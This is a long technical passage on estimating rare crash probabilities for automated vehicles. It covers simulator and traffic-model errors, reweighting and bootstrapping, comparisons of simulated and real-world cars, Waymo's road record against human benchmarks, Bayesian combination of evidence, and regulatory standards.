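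Suppose a car fails in 10 of every million stretches of real road but in only 4 of every million simulated runs. After 1 million naive runs, the analyst has about four failures and a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 10.2 per million, which includes the real rate. After 100 million runs, the interval is 3.6 to 4.4, which excludes the real rate because more runs reduce the sampling error but not the simulator's error.

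The errors can also cancel. If the simulated drivers are too careful and the simulated camera is too poor, the estimate of p may be right by luck, and correcting only the camera will then make the estimate worse.

### Reweighting stored runs

When the analyst knows how Q differs from real traffic, no new simulation may be needed. For runs drawn from Q, the failure probability under another distribution R is approximately

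p(R) ≈ (1/N) Σ [r(Xᵢ) / q(Xᵢ)] × 1{f(Xᵢ) ≤ γ}

where r and q are the two densities. This is the likelihood ratio from importance sampling, used here to change the traffic being described. If the runs came from an importance sampler, its density replaces q in the formula. The sum needs only the failing runs and the total number N, so an analyst who has stored the conditions of every failure can test a new weather distribution in seconds.

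Suppose 3 million runs contain 300 failures. It rains in half the runs, and two thirds of the failures happen in rain, but weather records show that it rains during 10% of actual driving.

| Weather | Share of runs | Real share | Weight | Failures counted | Failures after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 50% | 10% | 0.2 | 200 | 40 |
| Dry | 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 100 | 180 |

The total falls from 300 to 220, so p drops from 100 to 73 per million. Dry failures rise from 33% to 82% of the total, so an engineer deciding what to fix first would now look at them.

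The change can also reverse a comparison between two policies. Suppose a second policy fails 80 times per million runs in any weather. It looks safer than the first when half the runs have rain, because the first then fails 100 times per million. When only 10% of the runs have rain, the first fails 73 times per million and is safer. Testing both policies in the same unrealistic traffic can therefore still rank them incorrectly.

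Reweighting reduces the effective sample size of the 300 failures to about 146, which raises the relative error from 6% to 8%. This loss is small for a change to one variable, but small changes to many variables greatly reduce precision. Suppose the analyst moves the mean of each of 404 independent, normally distributed network weights by a tenth of its standard deviation. If the failures resemble the other runs in these weights, the effective sample size falls by a factor of about 57, leaving the equivalent of five failures. The analyst then needs new runs, as they also would if R included conditions that Q never produces, because reweighting can only adjust existing runs.

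### The weather in the OpenPilot study

The OpenPilot study's 2-to-1 ranking of rain failures above sunlight failures depends on the simulated weather, which Norden and colleagues set by formula rather than fitting to records. Cloudiness is equally likely to fall between 0 and 30 or between 60 and 100. Rain falls whenever cloudiness reaches 70, with a strength equal to the cloudiness. As a result, it rains in 42% of runs, and the rain is never light.

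If it rained during 10% of real driving, each rain failure would get a weight of 0.24 and each failure without rain a weight of 1.56. The 2-to-1 ranking would reverse, with a typical sunlight failure more than three times as likely as a typical rain failure. The ranking reverses whenever rain makes up less than about 27% of driving. This calculation assumes that rain was falling in all the rain failures and none of the sunlight ones, but the conclusion does not require much precision, because few American highways are wet 27% of the time and the simulated rain is always heavy.

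Other parts of the formula are unrealistic too. The sun's height is drawn uniformly between the horizon and directly overhead, a position it never reaches in the mainland United States, so low sun is probably too rare in the simulation. Water on the road is drawn separately from rain in the air, so a downpour can fall on a dry road. The published ranking is therefore not a good reason for engineers to start with rain.

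### Refitting the traffic model

Often nobody knows the correct distribution, only that the recordings are a limited sample. The analyst can then estimate how much p would change with a different sample by bootstrapping:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the recordings, with replacement, so that some recordings appear twice and others not at all.
2. Fit Q again, including any calibration to crash records.
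3. Compute p under the new Q.
4. Repeat perhaps fifty times and measure how much the estimates vary.

Each draw should take a whole driver or a whole trip, because successive moments of one trip are nearly identical. The Michigan programme's millions of time steps come from only 108 independent drivers. Drawing individual time steps would make the data look far more informative than they are.

The simulation literature calls the resulting variation input uncertainty. Henry Lam, a co-author of the Michigan lane-change study, explains the usual split in a 2016 tutorial, *Advanced Tutorial: Input Uncertainty and Robust Analysis in Stochastic Simulation*. If Q̂ is the distribution fitted to one possible dataset,

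Var(p̂) = Var[ p(Q̂) ] + E[ Var(p̂ | Q̂) ]

Var[p(Q̂)] is the data variance, and E[Var(p̂ | Q̂)] is the simulation variance. Suppose the estimates from fifty refits have a relative standard deviation of 35%, and each estimate has a sampling error of 10%. The data then contribute a standard deviation of √(0.35² − 0.10²), or about 34%. Quadrupling the number of simulation runs would reduce the total only from 35% to 34%. Halving the data contribution would take about four times as many recordings.

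Fifty complete rare-event calculations may take too much computation. A faster method is to reweight one stored set of failures to each refitted distribution, which works as long as the refits stay close to the original. All fifty estimates then share nearly the same sampling error, so the variation between them comes mostly from the data.

Bootstrapping does not reveal that the analyst has chosen the wrong formula. In the earlier braking example, the normal and Laplace curves differed 5,500-fold at 8 metres per second squared. If the true distribution is Laplace and the analyst fits a normal distribution to 100,000 observations, the bootstrap estimates at that deceleration will vary by only about 10%, but all of them will be thousands of times too low. Fitting several plausible formulas would expose the problem. Bootstrapping also cannot produce a behaviour that is absent from the recordings.

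The OpenPilot traffic draws its driver weights at random, and this randomness may partly reflect uncertainty about how people drive. Averaging over the draws can hide that uncertainty. If half the plausible driver models gave 1 failure per million runs and half gave 199, the average would be 100. Enough runs would produce a narrow interval around 100, even though no model gives a value near it. Reporting p separately for each driver model would show the disagreement.

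### The worst case over nearby distributions

A more cautious analyst can ask for the highest failure probability under any distribution close to Q. This approach, distributional robustness, needs a definition of "close". A common one uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as the cross-entropy method does. If Q gives failures a probability p and the divergence may be at most d, the worst case is the larger solution r of

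r × log(r / p) + (1 − r) × log((1 − r) / (1 − p)) = d

When p is 1 in a million and d is 0.01, r is about 1.6 in a thousand. The bound is about 1,600 times the estimate, so it is useless for nearly any decision.

Yet a divergence of 0.01 is small. Shifting the mean of a normal distribution by 0.14 standard deviations is enough to produce it. Suppose a run fails when a standard normal variable exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of 1 in a million. Moving the mean by 0.14 towards failure only doubles p. The worst case is so much higher because the entire divergence comes from making every failing condition 1,600 times as common, while the rest of traffic barely changes. To guarantee that p at most doubles, the analyst would have to know that the divergence is below 4 in 10 million, and no realistic quantity of recordings could establish that.

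Real errors in a traffic model aren't concentrated in the conditions under which one particular car crashes, so a useful set of distributions should specify what may vary. In the invented rain case, p is 70 per million if it rains during 5% of driving and 77 per million if it rains during 15%. This range is narrow, and a meteorologist could defend the 5% and 15% limits, but it accounts only for error in how often it rains.

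The shape of a tail can also narrow the set. Suppose that 1,000 in every million observations show braking harder than 6 metres per second squared, that tyre grip limits braking to 10, and that the car is in danger above 8. The possible frequency of dangerous braking depends on what the analyst assumes in between:

| Assumption about braking between 6 and 10 m/s² | Most that can exceed 8, per million |
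|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Harder braking is never more common than gentler braking | 500 |
| The density also falls more and more slowly, reaching zero at 10 | 250 |

Lam and Mottet (2017) develop this kind of argument in *Tail Analysis Without Parametric Models*. They assume that beyond some point the density is convex, meaning it flattens out as it falls, and look for the worst tail that fits the estimates at that point. The normal, Laplace and power-law tails all have this shape far enough out, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between them, but the range of possible answers is wider. Without a physical limit such as tyre grip, the worst case can put much of the tail at absurdly large values.

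The effect of the missing tail also depends on how failures arise. Lam and colleagues argue in *On the Impacts of Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Simulation* (2019) that heavy-tailed problems are much more vulnerable to it. They consider sums of several random quantities. With heavy tails, a very large sum usually comes from one enormous value that is missing from the data, whereas with light tails it usually comes from many fairly large values that the data include. If driving errors follow a power law, as Chen and colleagues found, their tails are heavy, and estimates of p are more vulnerable to this problem.

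### A verified controller outside its domain

Sinha and colleagues measured how a change in P₀ affected a formally verified controller for MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must climb out of a valley. Other researchers had proved that the controller, a neural network, scores above 90 from every starting position between −0.59 and −0.4 if the car starts at rest.

Sinha and colleagues kept the starting positions the same but drew the initial speed from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The failure probability rose from exactly zero to 16 per million. They estimated this from 50 million naive runs, enough for about 800 failures, so the sampling error is about 4%.

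The proof was correct, but it did not apply to a moving car. The result shows that something proved with certainty in one model can fail to hold in a slightly different one. "Slightly" is debatable, because the top speed in the standard version of the exercise is 0.07, and a typical disturbance is a seventh of that.

A Kullback–Leibler bound would not have covered this change, however large d was. The original distribution gives no probability to any speed other than zero, so the divergence to the new one is infinite. Sets defined by such a bound can therefore exclude ordinary changes, even though they can also include absurd ones. Sets based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far conditions have to move to turn one distribution into the other, do include small changes in speed.

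### The same car in simulation and in reality

So far we have assumed that the simulated car behaves like the real one. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested how closely the two match, using a small-scale car on indoor tracks and a simulation of both. They ran two driving systems. A modular system detected obstacles with a depth sensor, planned a path and followed it. An end-to-end system used one neural network, trained on real camera images, to turn images into driving commands.

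On an easy course, both systems passed every test. The harder courses gave these failures:

| Course and system | Physical car | Full simulation | Real car, virtual obstacles added to its sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on and just after a bend, modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Unfamiliar room, modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
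| Unfamiliar room, end-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Simulation ranked the two systems in the wrong order on the course with the bend. It made the end-to-end system look worse than it was on that course and better than it was in the unfamiliar room, so no single correction factor could fix both results.

The modular system failed because of its perception. When the experimenters gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs, both on the physical car and in simulation. The simulated car also turned left about 45% too tightly, but this did not change the outcome on that course. An analyst who compared only how the real and simulated cars move would have worked on the wrong part of the simulator.

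These samples are small. If the modular system were equally likely to fail in both settings, a split as uneven as four failures against none would still occur in about one experiment in thirteen. The end-to-end network had also trained only on real images, so simulated ones were unfamiliar, and a company would probably test its network in a simulator that the network was known to handle. The physical runs with virtual obstacles reproduced the real results well, but they take as long as real driving, which is too slow for millions of runs.

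Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several firms, also said that evidence from simulation does not always transfer reliably to the vehicle. One pointed out that a neural network may behave differently after engineers convert and compress it for the car's computer. In that case, the software tested in simulation differs slightly from the software in the car.

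Some studies test a driving system without its perception software. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the Michigan group gave Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, the true positions of everything around it. Over about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, the group estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles. This estimate applies to the planning software, and the complete car would probably crash more often.

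The group also drove a real car with this software around the Mcity track among virtual traffic from the simulator. It observed a variety of crashes consistent with the simulation but reported no crash rate for these laps. Because the traffic was virtual and perception was again bypassed, the comparison mainly tests the car's mechanics and control. The group names simulated sensor data and human behaviour as the two main sources of the gap between simulation and reality.

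### What paired tests can establish

Only 34 of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues report safety outcomes such as collisions or near misses. Many others compare images, sensor readings or paths. A more realistic picture may leave the car's driving unchanged, while a small timing error can turn a near miss into a crash. The review asks researchers to run matching tests in simulation and in reality and publish the full table of passes and failures. An invented table of 1,000 pairs shows why the totals are not enough:

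| | Passes on the road | Fails on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 940 | 20 |
| Fails in simulation | 20 | 20 |

The failure rate was 4% in both simulation and reality, even though the simulation missed half the real failures and half the failures it produced were false alarms.

For very small probabilities, the missed failures are the greater difficulty. The rate on the road is

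p(road) = p(simulator) × P(road fails | simulation fails) + (1 − p(simulator)) × P(road fails | simulation passes)

Suppose p(simulator) is 1 in a million, but 1 in 10,000 runs that pass in simulation would fail on the road. The real failure probability is then at least 100 times the estimate. To show with 95% confidence that such misses are rarer than 1 in a million, a tester would need about 3 million paired runs, each done both in simulation and on the road, with no misses. The road runs would then nearly be enough to estimate the failure probability without the simulator.

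Paired tests are more practical for measuring individual errors. If a real camera in heavy rain detects a stopped car 10 metres later than a simulated camera does, engineers can measure that delay in a few hundred trials and add it to the sampled conditions X. The error then becomes part of the traffic distribution, so reweighting and refitting can account for it. This works only for errors that engineers have thought to measure.

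Another use of paired tests is to correct an average. *Sim2Val* (2025) took events from road tests of an end-to-end driving policy, such as intersections and stops, replayed two seconds of each recording, and let the simulator continue for eight more. This gives a road value F and a simulated value G for the same event. The corrected estimate, which statisticians call a control variate, is

estimate = average F − β × (average G in the paired events − average G in all simulated events)

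Suppose the average distance from the lane centre is 20 centimetres in 500 road events, 18 in their simulated copies, and 16 in 50,000 simulated events of the same kinds. The paired events were evidently harder than usual. With β at 1, subtracting the difference between the two simulated averages gives a corrected road average of 18 centimetres. The simulator consistently underestimates the distance by 2 centimetres, but this error cancels out in the subtraction. If the squared correlation between F and G is 0.5, a large number of simulated events halves the variance, as doubling the number of road tests would.

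The on-road study's measures included lane-centring error and distance to the nearest road user, which have a value in every event. A crash that happens once in a million runs will almost certainly not appear in 500 paired events, so there would be no correlation to use. The method is therefore useful for everyday driving and perhaps for moderate near misses, but it can't correct a very small p directly.

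### What to report with p

The sampling error, the traffic error and the simulator error call for separate entries. With the invented figures used above, a report might include:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | Time-to-collision of 0.1 seconds or less during a 10-second run |
| Estimate and sampling error | 73 per million runs, ± 6 |
| Variation from refitting the traffic data | ± 25 per million |
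| Range over stated alternatives | 70 to 77 per million if it rains during 5% to 15% of driving |
| Parts of the distribution chosen without data | Starting gaps and speeds |
| Differences from the real car | No radar; the software ran on a different computer |
| Paired tests | Number of pairs, missed failures and false alarms |
| Conditions left out | Night, snow, roadworks |

The table should also list any quantities the analyst fitted to crash records. Combining all this into one wider interval would require guessing the variance of the simulator error, which is unknown, and the interval would then look more scientific than it is.

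Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between P₀ and the real environment could lead to overconfidence, and they want regulators and industry to standardise the operating domain for each task. A shared distribution would stop manufacturers from choosing easy traffic for their own tests. The standard should also include a range of alternative distributions, because an error in the shared one can still favour one car over another, as the rain case showed.

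The OpenPilot study meets part of this standard. Norden and colleagues disclosed their assumptions and gave intervals for the sampling error. They did not estimate the bias from a wrong base distribution P₀ or compare the simulated car with a real one, so the total error in their failure rate per mile is unknown.

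## Checking the estimate against road records and deciding what it supports

A crash rate measured on the road has no traffic error and no simulator error, because the traffic, the sensors and the car are all real. Its weakness is that serious crashes are so rare that even a large fleet has only a few.

### How many miles it takes

The 3/n limit on behaviour that never appears in n recordings also applies to crashes that never happen in n miles, and statisticians call it the rule of three. If a car crashes at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of n crash-free miles is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when

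λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 1 million miles without a crash, the analyst can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 per million miles.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that its death rate is no higher than a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a death, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains. One death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which at the benchmark rate means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries. This became a standard argument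 for simulation, and both Norden and colleagues and the Michigan group cite it.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that mileage estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. With no crashes, for instance, the normal approximation gives a rate of zero and a standard error of zero. The objection hardly affects the estimate of 8.8 billion miles, since the approximation works well with 96 deaths, but it matters for a fleet with one or two deaths.

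The assumption of 100 cars is out of date. Waymo's robotaxis had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. At that rate, about 100 million miles every six months, a fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, but 8.8 billion would still take more than 40 years.

### What the road record now shows

Waymo compares its crashes on city streets in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta with those of human drivers in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and percentages. The intervals don't include uncertainty in the human benchmark, so they are somewhat too narrow.

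| Outcome, to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The mileage is ample for assessing crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags. It is also enough to show a large reduction in serious-injury crashes, but three such crashes are too few to tell whether they are seven times or ninety times rarer than with human drivers. Some single-city results are much weaker. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. Even if Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, they would have none about 15% of the time by chance.

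Waymo has still driven too few miles to show a statistically significant difference in deaths, so it publishes no separate death rate. At the national rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect three or four deaths in Waymo's 271.3 million. Even a record with no deaths would only show that the rate is below 1.1 per 100 million, slightly under the national rate. If a fleet's true rate were a fifth of the RAND benchmark, it would have about one death in 435 million miles, just few enough to show that its rate is below that benchmark. Waymo could reach that distance in spring 2027. However, a national rate is a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes motorways and country roads.

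These totals also combine many versions of the software. Waymo's page lists an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, which leaves about 46 in the next 200 million, so the rate fell from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles. A different mix of cities or a change in counting may explain part of the drop. The pooled rate doesn't describe the version now on the road, which could be better or worse than average, but simulation can test that version by itself.

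Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain very little of the difference. The insurer Swiss Re led the analysis with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

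These results do not automatically apply to other roads or other companies. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

### Making the benchmark fit

Waymo's injury-crash rate varies fairly little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's reported reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles mainly because the benchmarks differ, so how the company calculates them matters.

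Comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers must count the same kind of crash for both. American regulators require operators of driverless cars to report any contact that causes damage or injury, however slight. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Human drivers often don't report such bumps to the police, so Waymo focuses on crashes that injure someone or deploy an airbag.

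People also fail to report some injury crashes. Waymo raises the human benchmark to compensate, using a national estimate that police records miss 32% of them. In September 2026, it announced that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. Without the adjustment, that figure would be about 510, a reduction of about 74%. The improvement would still be large, but more than a third of the announced number depends on one estimate, which may not fit these cities. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of driverless and human crashes, instead brackets the uncertainty on both sides about which crashes are reportable to the police.

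The comparison also depends on whether the human rate counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, vehicles in the United States traveled 3.2 trillion miles, and police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Compared with the first, a fleet that crashes exactly as often as human drivers would look almost 80% worse.

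Roads differ within a city too. Waymo uses what it calls a dynamic benchmark, which weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of the fleet's miles driven there:

benchmark = Σ (share of fleet miles in area) × (human crash rate in area)

Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3. A robotaxi fleet with 4 crashes per million miles looks a third worse. But if the fleet does three quarters of its driving downtown, human drivers with the same mix would average 5, so the fleet's crash rate is 20% lower than theirs.

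The same adjustment should be made for time of day, because crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo can't do this with its present data, since the human mileage figures are annual averages. Without the adjustment, the fleet could look safer or less safe than it is, depending on how much of its driving happens at night compared with everyone else's.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is a reasonable benchmark for estimating how robotaxis change the number of crashes in a city, but not for judging whether a robotaxi drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in its tests of collision avoidance, but it cannot turn this model into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

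### Autoware against human drivers

The benchmark also affects the Michigan group's result from October 2026. The driving software Autoware had a simulated crash rate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 332 miles. The group compares this with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile for the average human driver and concludes that Autoware crashes about 1,000 times as often.

The factor of 1,000 is probably too high. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* describes the human figure as crashes per mile. If that figure counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles, the comparable rate for one car is about 1.8 times as high, or 5.4 per million miles. The simulation also counts impacts below 5 miles per hour, many of which police would never record. But even if police missed 70% of all human crashes, the human rate would rise only to about 18 per million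 miles, and Autoware's would still be about 170 times as high. Although the exact factor is uncertain, this version of Autoware clearly drives far worse than people do, even with perfect information about other road users.

The group also tested 14 basic driving skills, which it calls behavioural competencies, each in 33 to 99 prepared situations. It ran every situation three times, and Autoware failed a competency if it had a single collision. Autoware passed six: following a car, responding to a cut-in, responding to a car drifting from the neighbouring lane, letting a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk, dealing with a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane, and obeying traffic lights.

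The eight failed scenarios differed widely in how often they ended in a collision. Autoware hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs and oncoming vehicles that strayed into its lane in 71%, but it collided in only 2.6% of unprotected left turns. The list of passes and failures is therefore a poor guide to how often the car would crash in traffic, which also depends on how often each situation arises. Still, the high collision rate with pedestrians gives engineers a place to start.

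The group tested two of these competencies on a real track with a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5. The car passed all ten cases, five with a left-turning vehicle and five with a pedestrian dummy. If the cases were random draws, ten passes would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. The group presents these tests as a demonstration of the method, not an assessment of the car.

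### Comparing a simulated rate with the same car's record

The Autoware result compares simulated software with human drivers, so it doesn't show whether the simulation predicts Autoware's own crashes on the road. Checking this requires a simulated crash rate and a road record for the same system.

OpenPilot had driven more than 10 million miles on public highways. At its simulated rate of one failure per 1,250 miles, that distance would have produced about 8,000 crashes or extreme near misses, yet Norden and colleagues mention a lack of publicly discussed incidents. The estimate could still be right, because it is for a camera-only car without a supervising driver to brake or steer in time. Also, nobody had published rigorous safety statistics for the road miles.

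Norden and colleagues could compare their figures with only one kind of road data, disengagements, which are occasions when a human driver takes control. In 2018, Comma AI claimed one per hour, or about one per 45 miles at the speeds in the simulation. Waymo claimed one per 11,000 miles, Cruise one per 5,200, Zoox one per 1,900 and Nuro one per 1,000. These numbers are nearly useless for checking a failure probability, because a cautious driver takes over more often than a relaxed one in the same car, the companies set their own criteria, and most disengagements would probably not have ended in a crash.

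A better comparison would start with every takeover on the road. Engineers could reconstruct the moments before each one, let the software continue in simulation, and count the cases in which the time-to-collision falls to 0.1 seconds or less. This would give a road rate for the same event counted in the original simulation. The method relies on simulated drivers for the few seconds after the takeover, but the situations come from real traffic.

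Waymo has both simulated and road evidence for its own cars, although they measure different events. It reconstructed fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The road record, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, is broadly in line with this. But the reconstructions include only crashes that people had, so any crashes that only the software would cause would appear only in the road record.

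For most companies, the practical way to test a simulation is to start with common events. A simulation that predicts minor collisions, airbag deployments and injuries at the rates later seen on the road deserves more trust when it predicts a death rate that cannot yet be checked against road records. If its rate for minor collisions is wrong by a factor of five, there is little reason to believe its rate for deaths.

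### Combining the simulation with the road

An analyst with a simulated rate and a short road record need not choose between them. A simple way to combine them is to treat the simulation as if it were some earlier driving, with a crashes in b miles. In Bayesian terms, this describes the analyst's initial uncertainty about the rate by a gamma distribution, a standard choice for rates that cannot be negative. If the car then has k crashes in n road miles, the combined estimate is

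(a + k) / (b + n)

Suppose the simulated rate is 2 crashes per million miles and the analyst gives it the weight of one crash, so it counts as one crash in 500,000 miles. The car then has 8 crashes in 2 million road miles, or 4 per million. The combined rate is (1 + 8) / (500,000 + 2,000,000), or 3.6 per million miles, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.3. The road record gets 80% of the weight because it supplies 80% of the miles. Insurers call this share the record's credibility and use it to set prices for customers with short histories.

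The result depends heavily on the weight given to the simulation:

| Weight of the simulation | Counts as | Relative error this implies | Combined rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 crash | 0.5 million miles | 100% | 3.6 |
| 10 crashes | 5 million miles | 32% | 2.6 |
| 100 crashes | 50 million miles | 10% | 2.1 |

The weight should reflect the total error in the simulated rate, including errors in the traffic distribution and the simulator. Using the number of simulated failures as the weight accounts only for sampling error. For an estimate based on 100 failures, the sampling error is 10%, which would seem to justify the last row, but nobody can claim a total error of 10% without checking the traffic distribution and the simulator. A weight of one crash means that the simulated rate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, which seems a fair starting point for a simulator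 without a record of correct predictions.

Before combining the simulation estimate with the road record, the analyst should check whether they agree. If the true rate were 2 crashes per million miles, we would expect 4 crashes in 2 million miles, and there would be only about a 5% chance of 8 or more. A count that high is a reason to look for the cause of the difference, for example by checking whether the road crashes are of a type that the simulation lacks. The calculation also assumes that the simulation and the road record count the same event and that the software hasn't changed between them.

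A gamma distribution implies probabilities for the crash rate that the analyst may not believe. With a weight of one crash, it gives about a 5% probability that the true rate is below 0.1 per million, a twentieth of the simulation's estimate. Each crash-free mile then makes such low rates more probable. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and co-authors have developed conservative Bayesian methods that avoid this problem. The analyst states only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution consistent with them.

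For example, suppose an assessor is 90% confident, on the basis of simulation, that the crash rate is at most 1 per million miles, and will say nothing more. The car then drives 2 million miles without a crash. To find the lowest justified confidence that the rate is at most 2 per million, we put the 90% exactly at 1 per million and the other 10% just above 2 per million:

0.9 × e⁻² / (0.9 × e⁻² + 0.1 × e⁻⁴) ≈ 98.5%

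Crash-free driving doesn't raise confidence that the rate is at most 1 per million. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability lies just above 1 per million, and such driving can't distinguish between two nearly equal rates. This worst-case approach may be too pessimistic for everyday engineering, but it suits a regulator because a manufacturer can't improve the result by choosing a convenient distribution.

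### What the rules ask for

None of the main rules and standards makes approval depend on a failure probability calculated in simulated traffic. Under United Nations Regulation 157, the test is whether a skilled driver could have prevented a collision in a particular situation, and the regulation sets no limit on the overall failure rate.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, comes closer. As adopted in 2022, it requires manufacturers to set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative value, although they may use other measures. At 25 miles per hour, that equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate on the road would take 750 million miles without a death, so a manufacturer that adopts the figure must rely mainly on other evidence before launch.

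Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it gives no number. This standard is stricter than Waymo's all-driver benchmark. It is also harder to express as a crash rate, for the same reason that Waymo's attentive-driver benchmark fails.

The industry standard ISO 34502 sets out a framework for testing in defined scenarios. Another, UL 4600, covers how to assess a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough. Neither standard sets a maximum failure probability, but a probability estimated in simulation can serve as evidence in a safety case. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether to release new software, and uses the road record as a check afterwards. The Michigan group wants independent testers to measure crash rates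 before large-scale deployment, and says in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* that no systematic programme of this kind exists.

A regulator that adopted a limit would have to specify the event, the traffic distribution and the allowance for error as well as the number. Otherwise, manufacturers could meet the limit by choosing easy traffic and a lenient threshold.

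### Who bears the risk

A driving policy can also meet a limit on the average rate by moving risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers have 10 injury crashes per million miles, 9 that injure people in cars and 1 that injures a pedestrian. A policy that has 4 crashes that injure people in cars and 2 that injure pedestrians over the same distance has 40% fewer injury crashes overall but is twice as dangerous to pedestrians.

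Waymo's record shows no such shift for the groups it reports. Its cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against 93 expected from human drivers, 9 that injured cyclists, against 65, and 8 that injured motorcyclists, against 43. The smallest significant reduction was in front-to-rear crashes between vehicles, with 88 against 169. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* explains that a crash type becomes a smaller share of the total when it falls by more than the total does. Front-to-rear crashes fell by less, so their share grew. Still, a regulator might reasonably ask whether the cars brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them.

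Some shifts would not appear in this record. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. If a robotaxi stopped abruptly and two cars behind it hit each other while avoiding it, the crash would not affect Waymo's rate. A simulation can include it if the safety measure covers collisions between any two road users and the analyst compares the total with the total for the same traffic without the robotaxi.

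Regulators could set a separate limit for each group, but checking each limit takes more data. If wheelchair users are involved in 1% of failures, estimating their risk to within 10% by naive sampling requires about 10,000 failures, instead of the 100 needed for the overall risk. Importance sampling can make encounters with wheelchair users more common in the sample, but only if the traffic distribution includes such encounters.
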